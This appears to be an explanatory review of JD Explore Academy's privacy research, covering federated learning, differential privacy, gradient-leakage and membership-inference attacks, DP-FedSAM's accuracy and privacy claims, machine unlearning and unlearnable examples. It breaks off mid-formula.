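# JD Explore Academy's research on privacy-preserving and federated learning

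## The Academy and the place of privacy in its trustworthy-AI programme

JD Explore Academy is the research institute of JD.com, a Chinese e-commerce company. From 2021 the Academy's researchers worked on what they called trustworthy AI. Part of that work was on privacy, and looked at how to train a model on people's data without revealing the data.

The Academy's privacy papers take three approaches. The first is federated learning, in which many data holders train one shared model without sharing their raw data. Its researchers combined this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one data holder, can change the result. The second is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The third is unlearnable examples, which are data with faint noise added so that a model trained on them learns little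 of use. Privacy is a practical concern for a retailer such as JD, which knows what people buy and where they live.

### People and history

Bowen Zhou, chair of JD.com's technology committee, announced the Academy in November 2020, according to Yang's *In-Depth Report* (2021), an article on the company's blog. The Academy was to do basic research in six fields: AI, data science, decentralised computing, quantum computing, engineering and management, and "ethics and science". Its first president was Dacheng Tao, a machine-learning and computer-vision researcher.

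Zhou was promoting "trustworthy AI" before the Academy existed. In 2019 he proposed six principles for it: fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. Privacy is not on the list. It could be classed under accountability, but a research programme organised directly around the six principles would have had no privacy group.

JD Explore Academy's *Research Scientist*, an undated job advert for its trustworthy-AI group, lists four areas of work: deep learning theory and explainability, privacy preservation, AI ethics, and "AI + X". The contact is Fengxiang He, who led the group. Applicants needed at least two papers as leading author in top venues, such as the *Annals of Statistics*, and medals from mathematics competitions counted in their favour. The group seems to have been hiring for theoretical research rather than product development. Li Shen,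 another Academy researcher, worked on federated learning.

The people who set up the programme have since left. Zhou left JD.com in November 2021, according to a press report that Tsinghua University reposted when it made him a professor. Tao appears to have moved around spring 2023, judging by his affiliations on papers. DP-FedSAM, a method for private federated training from March 2023, lists him at JD.com, and the extended version from that May lists him at the University of Sydney. Affiliations are only a rough guide, because they lag behind moves and academics hold joint posts. Shen and He also took university posts, at Sun Yat-sen University and Edinburgh respectively.

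It's not entirely clear who runs the Academy now. In September 2025 JD.com's chief executive, Xu Ran, said that the company's founder, Liu Qiangdong (Richard Liu), had become director of "JD Research Institute", according to a short newswire item, GMT8 Press' *JD CEO Xu Ran* (2025). That is probably the Academy, whose Chinese name ends in the word for research institute, but it's unclear whether Liu still held the post in 2026. The vice-dean, Duan Nan, appears to be the working head. In May 2026 DoNews' *京东* news feed reported that two new laboratory heads, one for natural language and one for images and multimodal models, both report to Duan.

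Duan's programme has a different focus. ITBear科技资讯's *京东段楠论AI新趋势* (2026), a trade-press report from July, describes three stages: models for language, code and media; then AI in wearable devices and car cockpits; then robots. In September the company showed AI glasses for blind and partially sighted people, which use continuous first-person video to follow the wearer's surroundings. It also showed a dataset of 2,000 hours of first-person footage, some of it from homes and pharmacies, according to 凤凰网's *重磅！力压Gemini，中国开源全新交互AI模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal.

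Neither report mentions privacy. This is weak evidence that the privacy research has stopped, since both reports cover product news and a small theory group could publish for years without appearing in either. The omission does suggest that the Academy no longer advertises privacy, which is odd timing because a camera that runs continuously also captures bystanders without their consent.

### The 2021 white paper

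The Academy set out its early thinking in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. The paper was therefore policy advice as much as engineering. Its preface opens with Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI's "security, reliability, and controllability", then cites the G20's 2019 AI principles and presents the white paper as a way to turn such principles into working technology.

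The technology comes under four headings: stability (whether a system holds up when someone disturbs or attacks its inputs), explainability, privacy protection and fairness. In the preface, however, CAICT and JD Explore Academy name only the other three as "core issues" and leave privacy to the next sentence, in a longer list of qualities AI should have, next to clear responsibilities and tolerance.

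This gap alone doesn't show much, because privacy has its own section later. But Zhou's six principles have the same gap, and the two lists together make it likely that privacy entered the programme as a set of available techniques rather than as one of the concerns that prompted it.

The policy proposals include more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. On data protection, the main practical advice is to use more federated learning and differential privacy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, summarises the purpose of this advice as helping AI systems withstand cyberattacks. If that summary is right, the advice is aimed at outsiders trying to break in. Customers may be at least as worried about the company itself, and neither technique restricts what a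 company does with records already in its own database.

### What a trained model gives away

A trained model can leak personal data, such as someone's purchase history, even though it is a long list of numbers that doesn't contain the data in readable form. The white paper's privacy section covers two kinds of attack.

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, so an attacker who holds a record can feed it in and check whether the model gives the right answer with unusually high confidence. Reza Shokri and colleagues turned this into a systematic attack in 2017. They trained imitation models on data whose membership they knew, then used those models to learn how outputs differ for records seen in training. One of their targets was a model trained on hospital records, where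 membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

*Model inversion* uses a trained model to reconstruct information about its training data. Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart showed in 2015 that an attacker with a face-recognition model and a person's name could start from a blank image and keep adjusting it to raise the model's confidence in that name, producing a blurry but recognisable face. The attack recovers what the model associates with a person rather than a particular photograph, but this does little to protect privacy when each name in the model belongs to one person.

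### One round of federated learning

Both of those attacks target the finished model. Federated learning addresses an earlier problem, namely that someone has to collect all the data in one place to train the model at all. The data holders (the *clients*) might be phones, hospitals or companies. A standard round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$.
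2. Each chosen client $i$ trains the model for a few steps on its own data and gets slightly different parameters, $w_i$.
3. The client sends back only the difference, $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$. This is its *update*.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the old parameters:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of records client $i$ holds and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round. Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 records send updates of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.05. The weighted average is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.030 = 0.034, so the next round starts from 0.534. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have millions or billions of parameters and train over many rounds.

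No raw record has left its owner. It's tempting to conclude that the records are therefore private.

### Why keeping data local is not enough

A client computes its update from its data, and sometimes anyone who sees the update can recover the data from it. If a client trains for one step, its update is the *gradient* (how much, and in which direction, each parameter should change to reduce the model's error) times a known constant. For a single artificial neuron that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias times the corresponding input. So if the bias gradient is 0.3 and the two weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.5, dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the client's exact inputs, 2 and 5.

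With several examples in a batch and many layers, the sums get mixed together and division is no longer enough. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), by Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, describes an attack that works in this case. The attacker knows the model and sees a client's gradient. They start with a random input and label, compute the gradient these would produce, and repeatedly adjust them to bring that gradient closer to the real one. Eventually the invented image matches the client's almost pixel for pixel, and the method recovered text too. This showed that gradients can't be assumed safe to share, although the demonstration covered only batches of up to eight images, and the attack needed smooth activation functions, so Zhu, Liu and Han modified a standard network to use them.

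For images, the threat is now less serious than the 2019 result might suggest. In a 2025 review, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Pengxin Guo and colleagues tested three types of attack. They judged the type that Zhu's group introduced to be the most practical, though it performed poorly in realistic conditions. Attacks that use an image generator depended on too many favourable assumptions, and attacks in which the server tampers with the model were easy to detect.

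Text seems more vulnerable than images. In 2024 Ivo Petrov and colleagues presented DAGER, an attack that exploits the structure of language models. It lets a server that follows the rules recover whole batches of text exactly, up to 128 sequences at a time, from the gradients it receives. Text comes from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker can test candidate words against the gradient, which nobody can do with every possible pixel value. A company that wants to train a language model on its customers' messages should be more concerned by this result than by the one about images.

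### Differential privacy

What one would like is a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack somebody thinks of next. Differential privacy is the standard candidate. Take a randomised procedure $M$, such as a training algorithm with noise in it, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains an extra record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

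$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, any output must be nearly as likely without your record as with it. The *privacy budget* $\varepsilon$ sets how close the two probabilities must be. Leaving $\delta$ aside for now, if an output has a 10% chance without your record, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ including your record can raise that chance to at most about 11%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the maximum is about 27%. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula allows any probability up to 100%, because $e^8$ is nearly 3,000.

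This limits how accurate membership inference can be. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether you are in the data can be right at most 52.5% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% when $\varepsilon = 1$, and 99.97% when $\varepsilon = 8$. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well, but the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 8$ is very weak.

The *failure probability* $\delta$ allows some slack in the privacy guarantee, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of $n$ customers at random and publishes that person's whole file satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$, even though it always exposes one customer completely. So $\delta$ should be well below one over the number of people in the data.

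The definition also does not specify whether a unit is a single record or everything one client holds. *Client-level* differential privacy, which protects everything a client holds, gives a much stronger guarantee to someone with a thousand messages on their phone.

### Putting the two together

CAICT and JD Explore Academy did not present federated learning as a complete answer, and warned that it may even weaken privacy, a point that goes back to a theory paper from 2020. If one trusted organisation trains a model on everybody's data and publishes it once, outsiders see only that model. If 50 clients take part in each of 100 federated rounds, the server receives 5,000 updates, each computed from one client's data, and participants see many successive versions of the model. Privacy losses add up over these repeated releases. By the simplest accounting, 100 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ come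 to a total of 10. Sharper accounting gives a lower total, but the loss still grows with each round. Federated learning protects against the organisation that would otherwise hold all the raw data, but it may expose more to everyone else involved, so whether it helps on balance depends on which of these parties is the greater concern.

They proposed combining federated learning with differential privacy. Usually, the client first *clips* any update longer than a threshold $C$, scaling it down to length $C$, so that no client can move the model too far. Random noise is then added in proportion to $C$, enough to hide whether any one client took part.

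Both privacy and accuracy depend on who adds the noise. If each client adds it before sending its update, the server never sees a clean update, but the combined noise makes the model less accurate. If the server adds it after averaging, far less noise gives the same guarantee for the published model. But the server has already received the clean updates, and it can run Zhu's attack on any of them unless some further protection hides them. In both cases the noise obscures the signal the model learns from, and DP-FedSAM aimed to reduce the resulting loss of accuracy.

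## Federated training with differential privacy

The noise in differentially private training reduces accuracy, but it also limits how far a model can memorise its training data. *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) quantifies this benefit by bounding *generalisation error*, the gap between a model's average loss (its error score) on its training data and on new data. The paper came from the University of Sydney, not the Academy, but the Academy's researchers later built on it.

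### Why privacy limits overfitting

Suppose a shop trains a differentially private model on its customers' records. By definition, the model would have been nearly the same without any one customer's record, so its loss on that customer can't be much lower than its loss on a stranger. Since this is true for every customer, it is also true on average. For losses between 0 and 1, He and colleagues prove that the average gap is at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} + e^{-\varepsilon}\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, this bound is about 0.095.

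An average can hide occasional bad runs, so their main theorem covers nearly all runs. If the training set has at least $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{16}{e^{-\varepsilon}\delta}$ records, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{gap}| < 9\varepsilon\,\big] > 1 - \frac{e^{-\varepsilon}\delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof is by contradiction. If large gaps were more common than this, someone could train on many separate datasets and privately pick a result with a large gap. The whole procedure would be private, but its average gap would be too large for a private procedure.

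The theorem is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, it guarantees a gap below 0.09, provided there are about 332,000 records. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/9, it guarantees nothing, because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. He and colleagues improved an earlier bound of $13\varepsilon$ to $9\varepsilon$ and called the improvement significant because $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 10 in deep-learning experiments. But at $\varepsilon = 10$ the bounds are 130 and 90, so neither is informative.

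Privacy losses add up over training, but simple addition overstates the total. If each of $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$-private, the total is at most

$$\varepsilon' = T\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}$$

where $\tilde\delta$ is a small extra failure probability. For 100 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this formula gives about 5.3 instead of 10, with $\tilde\delta$ at one in 100,000. The total is lower because an output that makes your presence look likelier in one round is often offset by one that makes it look less likely in another. This formula for $\varepsilon'$ was already known, and He and colleagues tightened the accompanying $\delta$.

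This appears to be the theory paper behind the white paper's warning that federated learning may weaken privacy, but it doesn't really support that warning. Its section on federated learning gives an upper limit on what leaks when a central curator clips the updates and adds noise. It has no result for plain federated learning and doesn't compare federated with centralised training, where privacy loss also accumulates over the training steps. The gradient-leakage attacks are much better evidence for the warning.

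### How DP-FedSAM works

The Academy's main method for private federated training is DP-FedSAM, which Shi, Liu and colleagues presented in *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2023. Two of the six researchers, Li Shen and Dacheng Tao, list the Academy as their affiliation. The team started from DP-FedAvg, which adds clipping and noise to the standard federated round. They plotted how its loss changes as the parameters move and found a sharper minimum than in training without privacy. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the parameters, such as those caused by privacy noise, raise the loss a lot.

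Their remedy is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), an existing training method that looks for flat valleys. A round of DP-FedSAM has five steps:

1. The server picks $m$ of the $M$ clients at random and sends them the model.
2. Each client trains on its own data with SAM. At each step it computes the gradient $g$, moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes a second gradient $\tilde g$ there. It then goes back and uses the second gradient for its actual step, with step size $\eta$:

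$$\tilde g = \nabla F_i\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\tilde g$$

3. The client clips its update $\Delta_i$ to length $C$:

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

4. The client adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2/m$ to every parameter of the update.
5. The server averages the $m$ noisy updates, giving each client equal weight, and adds the average to the model.

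A simple approximation shows why flatness should reduce the effect of noise. Near a minimum, moving one parameter by $x$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 hx^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Random noise with variance $s^2$ therefore raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 hs^2$ on average, so halving the curvature halves this increase. Shi and colleagues also found that SAM produced shorter updates than ordinary training, so clipping removes less of them. SAM roughly doubles the computation on each client because every step needs two gradients.

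### How much noise this means

In the image experiments, 50 of 500 clients took part in each round, with $C = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.95$. After averaging, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of $0.95 \times 0.2 / 50 = 0.0038$. The model, ResNet-18, has roughly 11 million parameters, so the full noise vector has a length of about 12.7, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 0.2.

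Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction each round, while the updates tend to point in similar directions. But over 300 rounds the noise adds up to a length of about 220, and the updates can move the model by at most 60. The network has to keep working despite this noise, so noise tolerance is a sensible goal.

The paper's convergence theorem doesn't show this tolerance. Its bound has separate terms for clipping and noise, and the noise term is proportional to $\sqrt{T}\sigma^2C^2d/(m^2\sqrt{K})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $K$ the number of local steps. Apart from a constant factor, the bounds for the two earlier methods that Shi and colleagues use for comparison have the same noise term. The new bound improves only on the other terms, so the evidence for better noise tolerance is experimental.

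### Accuracy

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Shi and colleagues split it unevenly so that clients held different mixtures of classes. The top-k version of DP-FedSAM also keeps only the largest parameters of each update, which in these tests meant the largest 40%.

| Test accuracy (%) | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg | 38.23 | 43.87 | 46.74 | 49.06 |
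| Best earlier method | 39.39 | 46.64 | 50.18 | 52.91 |
| DP-FedSAM | 39.89 | 47.92 | 51.30 | 53.18 |
| DP-FedSAM, top-k | 38.96 | 49.17 | 53.64 | 56.36 |

DP-FedSAM beats DP-FedAvg by 1.7 points at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 4.1 points at $\varepsilon = 10$. Its lead over the best earlier method at $\varepsilon = 10$ is only 0.27 points, within the variation between runs. The top-k version has a clear lead from $\varepsilon = 6$ upwards, but two earlier methods beat it at $\varepsilon = 4$, so the claim that both new methods "consistently outperform" the old ones is wrong.

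Some of the competing methods' scores also need rechecking. The best earlier method scores exactly 0.40 points above the runner-up at all four values of $\varepsilon$, which would be unlikely in independent runs. *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, May 2023), an extended version of the paper, adds a similar table for CIFAR-100. In that table, the results for two competing methods are identical to those for two others, including the error margins. Whatever the cause, the comparison with plain DP-FedAvg seems more reliable than the comparison with the best competing method.

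All these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. *FedVSSAM* (2026) reports 77.05% for ordinary federated averaging and 78.75% for federated SAM on a similarly uneven split, apparently without privacy noise. The set-up is different, so the gap of more than 20 points only roughly measures the accuracy lost to privacy. SAM's 1.7-point gain there also suggests that some of DP-FedSAM's advantage is the ordinary benefit of SAM, unrelated to noise.

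The private models also overfit badly. In one CIFAR-10 test, DP-FedAvg reached 93.65% accuracy on training data and 50.05% on test data, and DP-FedSAM narrowed the gap only to 90.83% against 54.14%. The 2020 theorem guarantees nothing at such a large $\varepsilon$, so these results don't contradict it. The extended version adds a generalisation bound based on that theorem, but the bound improves as $\rho$ shrinks and SAM does less, so it can't explain why SAM helps.

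### What the privacy guarantee covers

DP-FedSAM does not improve on the privacy guarantee of DP-FedAvg, although Shi and colleagues claim that it has "a better privacy guarantee". Their formula for $\varepsilon$ depends on the share of clients sampled, the noise level $\sigma$, the number of rounds and $\delta$, and SAM changes none of these. They base the claim on a calculation of how much an update would change on average, before clipping, if one record changed. Differential privacy requires a worst-case limit, which here must cover a whole client. Clipping provides that limit, because one client can then move the average by at most $C/m$, with or without SAM.

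SAM can help privacy indirectly by reaching the same accuracy with a smaller privacy budget. DP-FedAvg needs $\varepsilon = 10$ to reach 49% accuracy, while DP-FedSAM passes 49% at an $\varepsilon$ between 6 and 8.

These budgets are still large. The paper's formula and settings give an $\varepsilon$ of about 10.8 after the full 300 rounds. The results at $\varepsilon = 4$ probably come from stopping after fewer than 50 rounds, which would help explain why they are so poor. Even at $\varepsilon = 4$, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a client took part could, in the worst case, be right 98% of the time.

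The choice of $\delta$ makes the privacy budgets look better than they are. In their review *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) advise a negligible $\delta$, below one over the size of the dataset. Shi and colleagues set it to one over the number of clients, 1/500, which would allow publishing one random client's data. With a $\delta$ of 1/100,000, the same 300 rounds would have an $\varepsilon$ of about 15.

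Tuning also weakens privacy. Shi and colleagues chose $C$, $\rho$ and the learning rate by trying several values and keeping the best. Every trial run uses the clients' data, and the reported $\varepsilon$ covers only one run. This is common in benchmark research and harmless with public photographs, but a company using customer data would have to include the trials in its $\varepsilon$ or tune on public data.

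A more serious problem is that the paper opens with the threat of a curious server, but its $\varepsilon$ assumes that the attacker sees only the average of 50 updates, which contains the noise of all 50 clients. If the server reads each update separately, only that client's noise protects it, and this is much too weak to hide a whole client. For a single round, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 48. An attacker who had already guessed a client's update could confirm the guess almost with certainty, though reconstructing the data from scratch would be far harder. The stated guarantee therefore needs either a trusted server or secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

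The top-k version has a further gap. In the extended version, the algorithm adds noise first and then drops the small parameters, while the privacy argument assumes the opposite order. Neither order gives the stated guarantee with less noise:

- **Noise first.** Each client's noise is about 450 times as long as its clipped update, so the client would mostly be keeping the parameters where the noise happened to be large. It would also remove part of the noise that the other clients rely on for protection.
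- **Dropping first.** This reduces the noise only if the client adds none to the dropped positions, as the conference paper describes. But then the pattern of zeros depends on the client's data and nothing hides it.

The best accuracies in the table therefore come with an $\varepsilon$ that the papers haven't established.

### Later work on flatness

Later researchers still aim for flatness but criticise how DP-FedSAM pursues it. SAM runs separately on each client, so it finds parameters that are flat for that client's loss. If clients hold different data, these flat regions lie in different places, and averaging the clients' parameters can produce a model that isn't in a flat region of the global loss. *FedNSAM* (2026) makes this criticism of federated SAM in general. *DP-FedPGN* (2025) applies it to the private case, arguing that DP-FedSAM's local training doesn't fully make up for the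 accuracy lost to noise. DP-FedPGN's method penalises the size of the gradient to look for parameters that are flat for the global model. Both papers promote rival methods, but the criticism is plausible, and DP-FedSAM's accuracies leave plenty of room for improvement.

### Must privacy loss keep growing?

Under the usual accounting, DP-FedSAM's $\varepsilon$ rises with every round, and enough rounds would exceed any privacy budget. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that this privacy loss can level off. Shen and Tao are both authors, but the paper lists them at Sun Yat-sen University and Nanyang Technological University, so it doesn't count as Academy work.

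They measure privacy loss by a number $s$. The attacker's task is as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $s$, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the round number, they get

$$s = \frac{2\mu VK}{\sqrt{m}\,\sigma}\sqrt{2 - \frac{1}{T}}$$

where $\mu$ is the initial step size, $V$ the limit on each gradient and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each client's noise. The last factor is 1 after one round and never exceeds 1.42, however long training goes on.

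Ordinary privacy accounting gives the same limit, even if the attacker sees every intermediate model. Later steps are smaller and leak less, so the squared privacy losses add up in proportion to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which stays below 2. However, the noise doesn't shrink along with the steps, so late rounds contain very little signal.

The bolder claim is that the privacy loss also levels off with a constant step size. Oddly, the formula for this case implies that privacy improves as the loss function becomes less smooth. The proof compares training with and without one record through a third sequence of models, which blends the two using weights between 0 and 1. But the formula gives the best value obtainable without that limit, which requires a first weight above 1. When the weights stay between 0 and 1, the smallest value the method can give grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as in ordinary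 accounting, so the constant-step result doesn't seem to follow from the argument.

Research on centralised private training also gives reason for caution. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. This is a worst case. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding the intermediate models may help when batches are small relative to the noise, but not when they are large. In federated learning, however, participants receive the intermediate models, so these are not hidden from them. Sun and colleagues also protect a single record, whereas DP-FedSAM's privacy budget covers a whole client. For now, it is safer to assume that each extra round of DP-FedSAM weakens privacy.

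### Accuracy and communication

Much of the federated research by Shen, Tao and their collaborators is about accuracy and communication, and has no formal privacy guarantee. *Achieving Personalized Federated Learning with Sparse Local Models* (2022), by Tiansheng Huang, Shen, Fengxiang He, Tao and two others, gives each client its own model with many parameters set to zero. FedSpeed, by a team that included Shen and Tao, lets clients train for longer between exchanges so they need fewer rounds. Sun, Shen and Tao prove in *Towards Understanding Generalization and Stability Gaps between Centralized and Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) that training through a central server generalises at least as well as training in which clients exchange models only with their neighbours. This paper again lists no Academy affiliation. Sending fewer parameters, or sending them less often, gives an attacker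 less information, but without noise there is no limit on what the remaining messages reveal.

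## Removing data from trained models and making published data unlearnable

DP-FedSAM protects people while a model is being trained, but it doesn't help those whose records are already in a trained model or whose photographs anyone can download. Two papers from 2022 address these cases, one through machine unlearning and the other through unlearnable examples.

### Deleting data from a model

When a shop deletes a customer's record from its database, models already trained on that record don't change. The reliable remedy is to retrain them without the record, but this takes a lot of computation if deletion requests keep arriving. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

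*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) presents a way to remove data from models trained by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). Of the three authors, only He lists the Academy as an affiliation. Ordinary training looks for a single good set of parameters. Bayesian inference aims for a probability distribution over parameters, called the *posterior*, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the data. For most models, nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so MCMC explores it with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The model consists of the points the walk visits, called *samples*, and its predictions average over them.

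This complicates unlearning because earlier methods adjusted explicit parameters, whereas here there are only samples from a distribution that has no formula.

Let $S$ be the training data and $S'$ the part to delete. An unlearning method achieves *ε-knowledge removal* if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_S^{-S'}\,\|\,\hat p_{S-S'}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat p_S^{-S'}$ is the distribution after unlearning and $\hat p_{S-S'}$ is the one that retraining would give. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

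This ε differs from the privacy budget in differential privacy, which is also written ε. A privacy budget limits the worst case for every possible record, and a company can calculate it without retraining. The unlearning ε is an average for one particular deletion, and measuring it directly requires retraining the model, which the company was trying to avoid.

### One shift for every sample

Fu and his co-authors simplify the problem by moving the whole distribution a fixed distance without changing its shape. To find the distance, they imagine gradually reducing the weight of the deleted data from 1 to 0. They calculate how fast the best position starts to move, then assume that it continues at that speed. This gives the *influence function*

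$$\mathcal I(S') = -\Big(\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p_S}\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta,S)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S'}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p_S}\nabla_\theta\log p(z|\theta)$$

and the update $\theta_i' = \theta_i - \mathcal I(S')$ for every sample $\theta_i$. The sum measures how hard the deleted data pull on the parameters. The inverse matrix divides this by how firmly the full dataset holds the parameters in place.

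Suppose you have 100 measurements that average 5, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and you want to estimate the curve's mean. With a flat prior (no initial preference for any value), the posterior is a bell curve centred on 5 with a variance of 1/100. Someone then asks you to delete a measurement of 15. Its pull on the estimate is 15 − 5 = 10, and the curvature from the full dataset is 100, so its influence is 10/100 = 0.1. Every posterior sample moves down by 0.1, so the new centre is 4.900. Retraining on the other 99 measurements gives 485/99, or about 4.899.

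The shifted posterior has nearly the right centre, but its variance is still 1/100 when it should be 1/99 for 99 points, so the model is as confident as if it still had all 100 measurements. Shifting can't correct this because it doesn't change the posterior's shape. The error is tiny here, though. The KL divergence from the retrained posterior falls from about 0.5 to about 0.00008, of which about 0.000025 would remain even after the best possible shift.

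### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, their method's ε exceeds that of the best shift by a term of order $|S'|^4/N^3$, where $|S'|$ is the number of deleted records and $N$ is the size of the training set. This term is negligible for a few deletions, but deleting twice as many records makes it 16 times as large. With 50,000 training records, $|S'|^4/N^3$ passes 1 at about 3,300 deletions.

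The proof requires two assumptions that probably don't hold for large neural networks. One is that MCMC has produced the exact posterior, but samplers for neural networks use small batches of data and stop after a limited time. In their image experiments, the researchers switched off the sampler's noise for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps because early noise hurts convergence.

The other is local *strong convexity*, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The proof requires this even for the loss on a single record, averaged over the posterior. The Gaussian example satisfies it because one measurement gives some information about one mean. But in a network with a million parameters, a single photograph would have to constrain all of them, and there are usually many ways to change the parameters without affecting the output for that photograph. So for neural networks, the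 case for the method depends on experiments.

### How much the method removed

In a simple test with 2,000 points in four clusters, the researchers deleted about 40%, and the adjusted model came close to the retrained one. The harder test used a small Bayesian neural network on CIFAR-10, the dataset from the DP-FedSAM experiments. The researchers deleted either 3,000 or all 5,000 images of one class, in batches of 64. The table gives the results for one of their two samplers. The last column is the share of deleted images that a membership inference attack still identified as training data.

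| | Error on deleted images (%) | Error on test images (%) | Identified as training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3,000 deleted:** original | 18.91 | 31.22 | 80.11 |
| after unlearning | 31.14 | 31.76 | 69.21 |
| retrained | 46.69 | 31.80 | 51.85 |
| **5,000 deleted:** original | 19.07 | 31.23 | 80.62 |
| after unlearning | 73.96 | 34.81 | 26.64 |
| retrained | 100.00 | 36.25 | 0.00 |

With 3,000 images deleted, unlearning closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the retrained one, measured either by the error on deleted images or by the attack. With the whole class deleted, it closed about two thirds. It was also much faster than retraining and worked better than briefly running the sampler on the remaining data. This is progress, but I would not call the data removed, because an attack still identifies 69% of it.

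The paper's own measure gives even less support. For the 3,000 deletions, the estimated ε fell by only 0.2%, from 4,079,510 to 4,070,590. The estimate is probably unreliable, because it compares distributions over several hundred thousand parameters or more using only 100 samples from each, so it doesn't show whether the method worked.

### Unlearning in large models

A typical large language model has one set of parameters rather than a collection of MCMC samples, so this algorithm doesn't apply to it directly. Other methods based on influence functions do apply, but they rely on similar approximations.

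Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact alternative in 2021. A company splits its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, it retrains only the model that used that record. The guarantee is simple, but the company has to plan for deletion before training, and each model learns from less data.

Approximate unlearning had serious problems in language models as of 2024. Weijia Shi and colleagues used their benchmark *MUSE* to test eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the deleted text, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage, and many reduced the models' general performance. The methods also worked poorly when deletion requests came one after another, as they do in practice.

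Compressing a model can undo much of its unlearning, a more basic problem that Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that year. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% when the team stored each parameter in only 4 bits, a common way to save memory. The methods had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding undid the changes. Newer methods may do better, but this result is a good reason to distrust any test that only checks whether a model still gives the old answer.

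### Noise that survives adversarial training

Someone who publishes a photograph can't send a deletion request to a company they have never heard of. *Unlearnable examples*, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, are meant to protect the photograph in advance. A model learns by correcting its errors, so Huang's team added faint noise that makes each image very easy to classify. The model learns to recognise the noise but learns little about what the image shows, so it does badly on normal images, which lack the noise.

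*Adversarial training* defeats this protection. At every step, the trainer makes the small change to each image that most increases the model's error, then trains on the result. Developers normally use this method to make models resistant to tampering, but here it also restores the errors the model learns from.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make noise that survives this. Four of the five researchers list the Academy, so this is much more clearly an Academy paper than the one on MCMC. They generate the noise by solving

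$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\;\min_{\|u_i\|\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|a_i\|\le\rho_a}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(x_i+u_i+a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

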